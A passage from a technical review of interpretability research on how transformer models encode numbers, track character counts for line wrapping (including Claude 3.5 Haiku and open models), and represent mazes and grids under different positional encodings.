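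They also offer a proof that every pair in the product's code depends on many pairs in the factors' codes. This claim is too strong for whole numbers, since the last digit of 347 × 258 = 89,526 depends only on the 7 and the 8. It is closer to true for the product's higher digits, which depend on all the lower digits of both factors.

BitTokens instead builds a number's input vector from the 64 bits computers ordinarily use to store a decimal. In binary, 347 is 101011011, or $1.01011011\times2^8$. One bit records the sign, eleven record the exponent, and 52 record the digits after the point. Each bit becomes an entry of 1 or −1 in the vector. The vector also includes the bits of 1/347, so the network can divide by 347 by multiplying by its reciprocal. An output layer predicts each bit of the answer separately.

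Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on web text, comparisons, sorting and arithmetic together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from $10^{-14}$ to $10^{15}$. The table compares their exact-match accuracy with the figures from Zhou and colleagues:

| Number encoding | Zhou: decimal addition | Zhou: multiplication | Kreitner: addition | Kreitner: multiplication | Kreitner: division |
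|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 99.85% | 81.21% | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Groups of up to three | 97.94% | 8.05% | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 100% | 98.56% | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | – | – | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

FoNE ranked first in its own group's tests but well behind single-digit tokens in tests by Kreitner and colleagues, even on addition, where its code should help most. Learning several tasks at once doesn't explain the difference, because FoNE also did worse than both kinds of ordinary token when Kreitner and colleagues trained models on addition alone. The most likely reason is that their tests used a much wider range of numbers. Each group found that its own method worked best, so a comparison by a third group would be valuable.

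BitTokens' lead also depends on how the models were trained. For multiplication and division, training began with easy problems and moved on to harder ones as the model improved. Kreitner and colleagues also scored answers by roughly the share of the 15 leading digits that were correct before the first error. In multiplication, BitTokens scored 0.991 with this schedule and single-digit tokens scored 0.893. Without the schedule, BitTokens scored 0.385 and single-digit tokens 0.484. A version of BitTokens that used decimal digits instead of bits scored only 0.526 with the schedule.

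Putting an answer into one token also has a drawback. When models were trained only to average short lists of numbers, those using BitTokens scored 0.534, while those using tokens of up to three digits scored 0.976. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that writes its answer in several tokens gets several passes through the network, while a model using BitTokens must finish the calculation in one. Their tests of GPT-5 show how much extra passes can help. It got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, which used an average of 8,749 tokens per problem.

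### A value in front of the digits

Dutulescu and colleagues keep the digits and put an extra token before them. A small network computes that token's embedding $f(x)$ from the number's digits, sign, length and number of decimal places. Since $f(x)$ is a learned summary of the digits, it is the number's "value" only in a loose sense.

When the model writes an answer, it doesn't yet know $x$, so it uses a vector $p(h)$ computed from the current hidden state $h$. Training adds up three errors:

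$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{true value}}+\mathcal L_{\text{predicted value}}+\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(p(h),f(x))\big).$$

The first two terms measure how well the model predicts the text when the extra token contains $f(x)$ or $p(h)$, and the third pulls $p(h)$ towards $f(x)$. This takes two passes per training example, which doubles the compute needed for training.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained from random weights on about 22 million problems from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, with each digit as its own token and inputs of up to seven digits. The better of two ways of building a number's value into its input vector raised average accuracy from 68.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 64.6% on division with fractions as answers, but only from 66.0% to 68.2% on addition, and it fell from 7.6% to 5.1% on remainders. On multiplication, it rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, but a 2024 method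 that writes a number's digit count before the number reached 54.5%.

The gain from the method shrinks from 5.9 percentage points at four digits to 2.9 at seven, which doesn't really support Dutulescu and colleagues' claim that the method is particularly robust for larger numbers. Besides carrying information about the number, the extra token gives the model more parameters and another position at which to compute. Adding a token without that information would show how much of the gain comes from the extra parameters and position.

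### Beyond the training range

FoNE's code repeats after its longest period. With periods up to 1,000, the numbers 347 and 1,347 get the same vector. An engineer can add longer periods, but if the training numbers are all below 1,000, the period-10,000 pair covers only the first tenth of its circle, and the network isn't trained on the rest of the circle.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on 60-digit addition, encoding the digits in groups of five within one token, and it averaged 97.42% accuracy. The test numbers were no longer than those in training. To test longer numbers, they combined FoNE's digit vectors with Abacus embeddings. Models trained on up to ten digits then did better on numbers of up to 50 digits than with Abacus alone, but this version uses one token per digit and still relies on Abacus to line up the columns. Kreitner and colleagues drew their training and test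 problems from the same range, as did Dutulescu and colleagues.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) ask whether success on a finite set of sums can ever show that a model has learned addition as a rule. The models in their main comparison added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues also tried six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range of lengths, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. They take their results as a sign that a favourable representation alone doesn't teach a model the rule.

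### Numbers in running text

Most of these experiments use bare arithmetic problems, but Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in a revised version of *FoNE*, also trained models with 117 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In passages that contained numbers, perplexity on the words alone was 67.4 with ordinary subword tokens, 55.9 with single-digit tokens, 49.2 with xVal and 46.9 with FoNE.

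FoNE performed best, but xVal achieved about three-quarters of FoNE's improvement over single-digit tokenization, even though xVal barely distinguishes large neighbouring numbers. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from using one token per number, which fits more text into the same number of tokens, rather than from encoding the exact value.

They also adapted a pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters. They kept its tokenizer, computed a FoNE vector for each number token and trained a projection from these vectors into the model's embedding space. After 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, accuracy was:

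| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Simplified FoNE |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition | 51.35% | 59.00% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 29.60% | 39.90% |
| Five-digit addition | 29.40% | 35.75% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 24.95% | 33.95% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 38.10% | 38.21% |

Despite these gains, the model is still far from the perfect scores of the small specialised models. A five-digit number still takes more than one token here, so the network receives the value of each piece and has to combine these into the value of the whole number.

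Replacing a written number with its value also discards its written form. With full FoNE, 1.5 and 1.50 get the same vector, although they can be different software versions. Kreitner and colleagues list the choice of precision and format as unsolved problems for using BitTokens in a commercial model. Dutulescu and colleagues' extra token preserves the written form because the digits stay in the text. Losing that form matters less where a number is always a quantity. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), for example, turns the prices of products a shopper clicked on into sines and cosines for a recommendation model.

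### From a useful code to a learned one

FoNE's data savings support the idea that periodic number features help a network learn to add. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that pretrained embeddings let a small GPT-2 learn addition perfectly, but those embeddings also contain whatever else the model learned about numbers from text. FoNE's result is cleaner evidence because its input contains only the periodic features. FoNE also guarantees that a linear classifier can identify a whole number's last digit, since all whole numbers that end in 7, for example, have exactly the same period-10 pair. *Convergent Evolution* found this property missing in some trained networks with strong periodic features.

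The success of a built-in encoding doesn't show that a model given plain digits would learn the same one. BitTokens, which encode numbers in binary, were the best of the five encodings in Kreitner and colleagues' comparison, yet Levy and Geva's probes of pretrained models worked far better in base 10 than in any other base.

We also don't know what the networks do with the codes. The experiments above measure accuracy, perplexity and compute, not hidden states, so they can't show whether a model with FoNE adds angles or first converts them into digits and adds those. The input makes this unusually easy to test. A researcher could change the period-10 pair of 347 from 7 to 8 and leave the other two pairs alone, producing a vector that matches no number. If only the last digit of the answer changed, the model would be taking that digit from the period-10 pair.

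## How does a model track the layout of text it reads as tokens?

Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. Each line holds as many whole words as fit, and the next word starts a new line. To continue such text correctly, a language model has to predict the line breaks, so it needs to track how many characters are already on the current line. Its input doesn't give this count directly, because tokens vary in length, their IDs don't reveal that length, and positional encoding counts tokens instead of characters.

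Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

### One line, token by token

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in the archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give an example with a limit of 50 characters. Its third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word is "aluminum". In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". If each word forms one token with the space before it, the count goes as follows:

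| Token | element | with | atomic | number | 13 | , | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with space | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Count so far | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

If a 50-character line already contains 42 characters, 8 remain. The word "tin" fits because it takes up 4 characters with its space, but "aluminum" takes up 9, so the model should break the line before writing it.

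The model also has to infer the line-length limit. The line before last has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53 with a space. The limit could be anything from 49 to 52, and the previous line doesn't narrow this down. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79, and some of the remaining uncertainty is justified, because "aluminum" would fit even with its full stop if the limit were 52.

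### Adding up learned lengths

Nothing in a list of token IDs indicates that "aluminum" is longer than "tin". The model has to learn the length of each of its many thousands of tokens and store it in the embedding. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle with an extra ripple. They also found features that respond to short, medium or long words, though some common tokens activated none of them.

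Wrapped text contains clues to the lengths of tokens. If a line ends 8 characters short of the limit, the next word and its space must take up at least 9. Haiku has features that track how much room was left when a line ended, which help it predict the first word of the next line. The same clue could help a model learn token lengths during training, though the study didn't examine how Haiku learned them.

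Attention heads in the first layer combine the lengths into a count. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the last line break. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. If it attends only to the line break for $s$ tokens and can then spread its attention over up to $r$ more, its output indicates roughly

$$4s\ \text{characters near the start of the line},\qquad 4(s+r)\ \text{characters further along},$$

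because an average token has about four characters. The head then adjusts this estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. One head switches after about four tokens and spreads its attention over four to eight, so its estimate goes from about 16 characters to at most 48 before the adjustment.

In the example, eight tokens of average length would total 32 characters, 10 fewer than the true count. An error that large would make "aluminum" appear to fit easily, so the model can't rely on the number of tokens alone.

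Different attention heads switch at different distances, and the model sums their outputs. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left out the feed-forward steps because attention affected the count four times as much as they did.

### A curve in six dimensions

After the second layer, a linear probe recovers the character count almost perfectly ($R^2=0.985$), but Haiku stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a single straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In those six dimensions, the averages lie along the curve in order of count. In the first three, the curve looks like a helix, much like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted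 to numbers.

They also described the curve with features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers. Ten features cover the range of counts, usually with two active at once. At the word "called", for example, a feature for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for 45 to 65 are both active. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so the model distinguishes higher counts less finely.

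Storing 150 counts along a curve is a compromise between giving each count its own direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing them all along one straight line. A straight line would require very long vectors or leave very small gaps between neighbours, and the network's rescaling of hidden states would shrink those gaps further.

The ripples in the curve follow from this compromise. If each count should resemble only its close neighbours, and the counts lay on a circle, the pattern of similarity would be a sum of waves, as in Karkada and colleagues' account of the months. A model using 150 dimensions could keep every wave, so the similarity could fall to zero and stay there. When the model uses only a few dimensions, it has to drop most of the waves, and the similarity falls below zero as the gap between counts widens, then rises again further out. Haiku's counts show this pattern.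 Line counts don't wrap around like points on a circle, but sines and cosines still captured at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible set of directions.

These waves therefore have a different origin from the period-10 features in number embeddings. They can arise whenever a model represents many ordered values in a few dimensions, even if the values' last digits don't matter.

Two interventions show that Haiku uses the curve. Deleting its directions from one early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens, and deleting random directions had little effect on either. In the second test, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" example from 42 to another value $c$ by replacing the hidden state $h$ with

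$$h'=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state for count $c$. They did this in three early layers at the last two tokens, and the probability of a line break changed with the count. Changing only the six curve directions was enough.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the line break that ends it. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare this width with the current count. If $c_i$ represents a count of $i$ and $w_k$ a width of $k$, the attention score depends on

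$$(W_Q c_i)^\top(W_K w_k),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The matrices rotate the two curves against each other so that $c_i$ lines up with $w_k$ when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends most strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever its width. In the hidden states, the cosine similarity between counts and widths reaches only about 0.25, but Gurnee and colleagues report that it comes close to 1 after the rotation. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

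This is a second reason to store counts on a curve. If count and width were single numbers, the score would be their product, which would keep growing as the line filled up instead of peaking near the limit.

The first boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining in the line as with 17, so one head isn't enough to determine how many remain. Two other boundary heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs vary most where the first head's varies little. Together, the three heads represent the number of characters remaining as a point on a curve in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variation. Changing the hidden state in those two dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

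Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku estimates the line width when earlier lines have different lengths. It might use the longest line so far or an average of recent ones.

### Does the next word fit?

The final step depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. In the "aluminum" example, one group of features raises the probability of "aluminum" while another indicates that the line is nearly full. Both activate a later feature that responds when the next word would exceed the limit. This feature raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word just fits.

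About 90% of the way through the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular directions. The next word fits if its length is no greater than the number of characters remaining, and this arrangement lets a flat boundary separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text and got an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranked a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

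Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself, which uses the actual next token, while Haiku has to predict one. The test also uses the length of a single token, so it doesn't explain how Haiku handles a long word that takes several.

### Strings that restart the count

If the model starts counting from where certain attention heads attend, an input that diverts those heads should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues found one such input, the string `@@`, by looking at what else these heads do. In a git diff, which lists the changes between two versions of a file, `@@` marks a place where the model may need to start counting. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to `@@` instead.

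When the researchers inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break properly. They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly code symbols such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`, disrupted the prediction much more. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

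The string also misled Haiku when the researchers directly asked the model to compare the lengths of two lines. This failure is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers predicted it from the attention patterns before testing it. It also shows that the count depends on cues the model learned from code and can misapply in prose.

### The same count in open models

Other researchers have since looked for this mechanism in models with public weights. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (draft, January 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, and T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026) covers several model families. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines, measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count. To compare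 models with different tokenizers, it counted any token containing a line break as a break.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variation in top three directions | Breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
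| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) |

The probe results don't predict accuracy well. The two Pythia models have almost the same $R^2$, but the larger one predicts far more line breaks correctly. The smaller model may represent the count but fail to compare it with the line width or predict the next word. The probe fits Gemma 3 poorly, even though its model family predicts line breaks well. A linear probe can easily miss a count represented along a strongly curved path.

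In the seven models, three directions capture most of the variation, compared with six in Haiku. None of them has its best probe in the first two layers, whereas Haiku's count is nearly complete there.

T-Tech's setup could explain part of the first difference. Its lines were all wrapped at 150 characters, so a count of 110 always leaves about 40. A probe trained to predict the count could therefore be reading the number of characters remaining, which Haiku computes only in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, so the same count can leave different numbers of characters.

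T-Tech also reports that the curve turns clockwise in Gemma 2 and GPT-2 but counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen. This difference is probably an artifact of principal component analysis, which leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. Flipping one sign reverses the rotation.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B, which T-Tech didn't do with any model. Removing the three strongest count directions at layer 5 raised the average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing random directions had no effect. Their probe at the same layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.86 on counts from 20 to 150, somewhat higher than T-Tech's.

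Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same kind of comparison in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. When the model writes a sentence of a given number of words, three attention heads in layer 18 track how much of the sentence is left. These heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers showed the model random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, each closed by a backtick. When they replaced the hidden states at those backticks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model ended its next string at about the shorter length.

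As in Haiku, the model represents the current position and the target length on curves, which the heads align with each other. The heads are also active near the ends of embedded tweets, DNA sequences and table cells padded to equal width. It is unclear whether they count characters, words or tokens. The model represents target lengths in words and in characters similarly, with a roughly constant conversion rate between them, as expected if it converts both to a common unit such as tokens.

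### A period of about 155

T-Tech measured how fast the curve turns in its two strongest directions. The fitted period was 154.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 in Qwen3 8B and 155.1 in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-2's was 177.1, with a worse fit. T-Tech gives these figures in tokens, but its positions count characters. It points out that the first three periods are close to the width of its lines.

This makes it doubtful that the 155-character period is a property of the models. A wave with that period completes almost exactly one turn over 150 characters. The slowest waves in a smooth, ordered set of values usually span the whole set, so an analysis that stops at 150 characters is likely to find a period near 150. If T-Tech had used 80-character lines, it might have found a period near 80.

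Todd and colleagues partly tested this. They also fitted the period on 150-character lines and got 154.77. A helix with that period explained 69% of the variation in Llama's hidden states for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. The hidden states didn't make a second turn in the same three dimensions. The period-10 pattern in number embeddings, by contrast, repeats across hundreds of numbers.

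The exact shape of the curve also seems to matter less than the order of the points along it. Todd and colleagues trained a small addition to Llama's weights to move the hidden states towards an ideal helix, without training it on the line breaks themselves. On lines of up to 300 characters, this reduced the average error in predicted line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training on the breaks directly reduced it to 4.6. Replacing the helix with evenly spaced points on a straight line worked almost as well as the helix, with an error of 8.4.

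Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so training must also have changed something outside the helix's three dimensions.

### Why is GPT-2 so much worse?

GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicts 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410m, about a quarter of its size, predicts 63.8%. Even the smallest Pythia model tested does better than GPT-2-XL. Within the Pythia family, accuracy does rise with size, from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. But T-Tech concludes that size alone can't explain why GPT-2-XL does worse, and that training data is the more likely cause.

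The training data are a plausible cause. GPT-2 learned from web pages, while Pythia's training text also includes code, emails and court opinions, where fixed-width lines are common. Learning to count characters does little to improve a model's predictions if wrapped text is rare in its training data.

But Pythia and GPT-2 also encode position differently. Pythia uses rotary encoding, as do Llama, Gemma and Qwen, while GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Haiku's counting heads depend on how many tokens have passed since the last line break. Rotary encoding makes that distance directly available to attention, whereas GPT-2 must compute it from two position vectors.

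GPT-2 uses absolute positions, but it may still be able to attend a fixed number of tokens back. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that its position vectors also lie on a rippled helix. If a matrix can shift positions along that curve, as the boundary heads do with character counts, a head can learn to attend at a fixed offset. Absolute positions might therefore make counting harder to learn, but not impossible.

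The tokenizers differ too, but both families have to learn how long each token is. GPT-2 uses a separate token for every space, which could affect what it learns from indented code but should matter little in T-Tech's test, which uses ordinary prose.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same network on the same wrapped text with each positional encoding, then repeat the comparison with different tokenizers. A tokenizer with one token per character would be especially informative. The model would no longer have to learn token lengths, because the number of tokens since the last line break would already be the character count.

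## Does positional encoding change the map a model builds of a maze or grid?

In a maze drawn row by row, a cell's place on the page determines its position in the sequence. A maze can also be a list of connections, such as (4,4) to (4,5) and (3,0) to (3,1). If the list is in random order, a token's position contains no information about where anything is in the maze. It only helps the model work out which two cells belong to the same connection.

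Researchers have looked inside models trained on such lists and compared a learned positional encoding with a rotary one. Most comparisons on drawn grids measure only accuracy, so they can show that an encoding helps but not that it changes the model's map.

### Mazes as lists of connections

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on these lists, each followed by a start cell, a target cell and the shortest path between them. Every cell had its own token, so nothing in the vocabulary linked (4,4) to (4,5), but training moved the embeddings of nearby cells closer together. A network with 9.6 million parameters found the exact path in 82.4% of new 6×6 mazes without loops. Linear probes could largely reconstruct the maze from one of its hidden states, at the token just before the path, but this does not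 show that the network used that information to choose a path.

To find out, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained many more models on mazes of 5×5 and 6×6 cells. Each connection took four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. They then examined the most accurate model for each positional encoding:

| | Learned positions | Rotary positions |
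|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| First-layer heads that gather connections | 3 | 4 |
| Features for each connection | one general, one specific | one |

The difference in parameters is exactly the size of the learned model's table of position vectors, 512 × 512.

### One feature or two

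In both models, first-layer heads at each semicolon attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection that just ended. The models therefore store each connection in the hidden state of its semicolon.

In the learned-position model, one head mostly attends to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two mostly attend to the rest. This split matches the colours of a chessboard. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection joins one cell of each colour. The rotary model's heads divide the cells less clearly.

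After position 100, the heads in the learned-position model attend five and seven tokens back instead, to the cells of the previous connection. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, so its last semicolon is at position 96, and only the larger training mazes have connections beyond that. The shift may therefore occur because the later position vectors received little training. Rotary encoding, which depends only on the distance between tokens, avoids this problem in the first layer.

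To see how the models store a connection, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's hidden states after the first layer. For each connection, they trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to detect the connection from the autoencoder's features at its semicolon. In the rotary model, a single feature identified a connection almost perfectly. In the learned-position model, the trees used two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. A second autoencoder trained on the learned-position model gave the same result.

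The researchers also checked that the attention heads produce these features. They replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average output from mazes that lacked the connection, and the features for that connection changed. In the learned-position model, each head mainly affected the connections expected from its side of the chessboard. The vectors the heads write also closely matched the autoencoder's specific features, but only after Spies and colleagues subtracted 0.6 times the general feature. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best match, so the agreement looks somewhat better than it is.

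Both models store the same maze connections but differ in the geometry of their representations. Spies and colleagues suspect that the general feature appears because the learned-position model doesn't fully separate positions from its map. This is plausible because the autoencoder has to reconstruct whatever remains of the learned position vectors, and a rotary model has no such vectors. If this explanation is right, the general feature may not be part of the map.

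### Adding a connection without adding text

To test whether the models use these features, Spies and colleagues switched them on or off and passed the edited hidden states to the later layers. For each connection, they tried 200 mazes and checked whether the model took the path that would be correct in the edited maze. In one example, they switched on the rotary model's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and the model changed its route as if that opening existed. In the learned-position model, switching on only the specific feature worked in 35% of cases. These results are good evidence that the models use their maps.

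Switching features on worked better than switching them off. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't, but the asymmetry may instead come from the test, because the two edits differ in strength. A missing connection has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers switched its feature on at every semicolon, at the highest value they had observed. Switching a feature off removes it from only one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. It also leaves the tokens for the two cells in the input, where later layers can still attend to them.

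This finding also comes from the rotary model alone. To test removal, the researchers had to start from mazes with an extra connection. The learned-position model couldn't solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training, so all its removal tests failed, and they don't show whether that model depends on the features.

Yet the same model could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers switched on the feature for that connection. Writing the connection into the input adds four tokens, which moves the start, the target and the path four positions further along, possibly to positions whose vectors received no training. Switching on the feature adds the connection without moving anything. The later layers can evidently handle more connections than appeared in training, at least sometimes, and the position vectors prevent the model from using a longer list.

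Only models with rotary encoding could solve any of the mazes with longer lists. This is the strongest evidence that the encoding has an effect, because it comes from every model in the search rather than just two. But it is evidence about accuracy, and doesn't show that all the learned-position models store connections as two features.

### One model for each encoding

The feature comparison uses one model per encoding, and the rotary model has four attention heads while the other has eight. Because the two models have the same total width, each of the rotary model's heads is twice as wide, which could itself affect how the heads combine two cells.

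The autoencoders also suited the rotary model better than the learned-position model. Spies and colleagues tuned the settings on the rotary model, and the final autoencoder reconstructed its hidden states with less than half the error found for the learned-position model. The second autoencoder for the learned-position model makes it less likely that the general feature was an accident of one autoencoder's training run, but it can't show whether another learned-position model would have the feature. Spies and colleagues claim only that positional encoding appears to influence how models structure their maps, and this evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

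*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later extended the causal approach to a real city, finding an accurate street map inside a network trained on random walks through Manhattan. Interventions showed that the network uses this map to choose legal turns, but a taxi needs more than legal turns to reach its destination. The paper studies how far a map explains navigation, so it doesn't settle whether positional encoding shapes the map.

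A proper replication would need many pairs of models that differ only in their positional encoding. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27 such pairs on a number puzzle, and the rotary model was more accurate in 25. They compared accuracy, but the same design would work for mazes if an autoencoder were trained on each model.

The best support for Spies and colleagues' explanation comes from image models. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that cut an image into 14×14 patches and treat each patch as a token. In four models with learned absolute positions, they used sparse autoencoders to find about 20 features that each responded to a particular band of rows or columns. When they set these features to zero in their main model, a probe's accuracy at identifying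 a patch's exact position fell from 99.7% to 22.9%. Later layers didn't restore the information.

Four rotary models had no comparably selective features. They computed positions in their attention steps, with separate rotations for rows and columns. Removing the row rotations reduced the accuracy of a probe for rows to chance but left most of the column information intact. When Mannes and colleagues removed all rotations from the first six layers and restored them afterwards, the later layers rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure.

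Only one pair of these models shared a training recipe, so differences in training might explain the other contrasts. But another model used both encodings. Its learned vectors supplied the spatial structure in the early layers, and its rotations supplied it in the late ones. Differences in training can't explain this, because both effects occurred in the same network. However, a token's position in an image is its place in the picture, while its position in a list of connections has nothing to do with the maze. The results make it more likely that learned position vectors leave extra features in the hidden states, but they aren't evidence that those vectors change how a model stores a connection.

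### Grids written row by row

On a drawn grid, the encoding can determine whether a model finds the right neighbours. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained small transformers on the Game of Life, in which each cell turns on or off depending on its own state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. The grid had 8×8 cells and its edges wrapped around. Models read eight successive grids, one token per cell, and predicted the next eight. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right:

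| Positional encoding | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Rotary, one position along the sequence | 39.1% |
| Rotary, separate row and column | 100% |
| Learned absolute | 100% |

The two-dimensional version turns some pairs of coordinates by an angle proportional to the row and the others by an angle proportional to the column. In the notation of the first section, the score between a query at row $r$ and column $c$ and a key at $r'$ and $c'$ is

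$$q^\top R^{\text{row}}_{r'-r}\,R^{\text{col}}_{c'-c}\,k,$$

so it depends on how many rows and columns separate the two cells.

With one-dimensional positions, a cell's left neighbour in the previous grid is usually 65 tokens back. For a cell in the first column, the left neighbour is at the other end of the row, only 57 tokens back. There is always a cell at both distances, so distance alone doesn't show which one is the left neighbour. This fits the location of the errors, 95.4% of which were in the 28 border cells, although these make up less than half of the grid.

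The rotary models had identical parameter counts and starting weights, so this is clearly an effect of training. But the learned absolute encoding did just as well as the two-dimensional one, so a model can learn the layout from one-dimensional positions if each position has its own vector. Guo and Liu also tested models on rules that weren't in the training data. Two-dimensional positions raised a larger model's accuracy from 82.6% to 99.3% but didn't help a smaller one. When each token also included the cell's neighbourhood in the previous grid, the gains missed the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Guo and Liu don't claim a robust improvement on new rules.

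The distance between tokens can also make one direction harder than another. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In *The role of positional encodings in the ARC Benchmark*, Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025) trained one copy of CodeT5+, a language model for code, on a puzzle that requires drawing a line between two pixels of the same colour at opposite ends of a row. They trained another copy on the same grids turned by 90 degrees. The model did much better with rows than with columns. Its relative encoding favours nearby tokens, and the two ends of a column are many more tokens apart than the two ends of a row.

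Changing the encoding to favour the relevant tokens improved the results on columns. That supports the explanation, but it also gives the model part of the answer, because someone has to know in advance which tokens are relevant.

Costa and colleagues then trained models from random weights, each on a single type of puzzle. Models with a two-dimensional sinusoidal encoding were the most accurate with 10,000 examples, but those with ordinary rotary encoding were slightly ahead with 100,000. Building rows and columns into the encoding therefore mainly reduced the number of examples needed, much as building in number values did for addition. Because each model was trained on only one type of puzzle, the results don't show whether the encoding helps a model infer a new rule, which is what ARC is meant to test.

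A model without positional encoding can accept a maze of any size, which is why the maze solver in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) has none. The paper reports nearly perfect accuracy on 39×39 mazes, the size used in training, but lower accuracy on 99×99 mazes.

### Rows and columns in ordinary text

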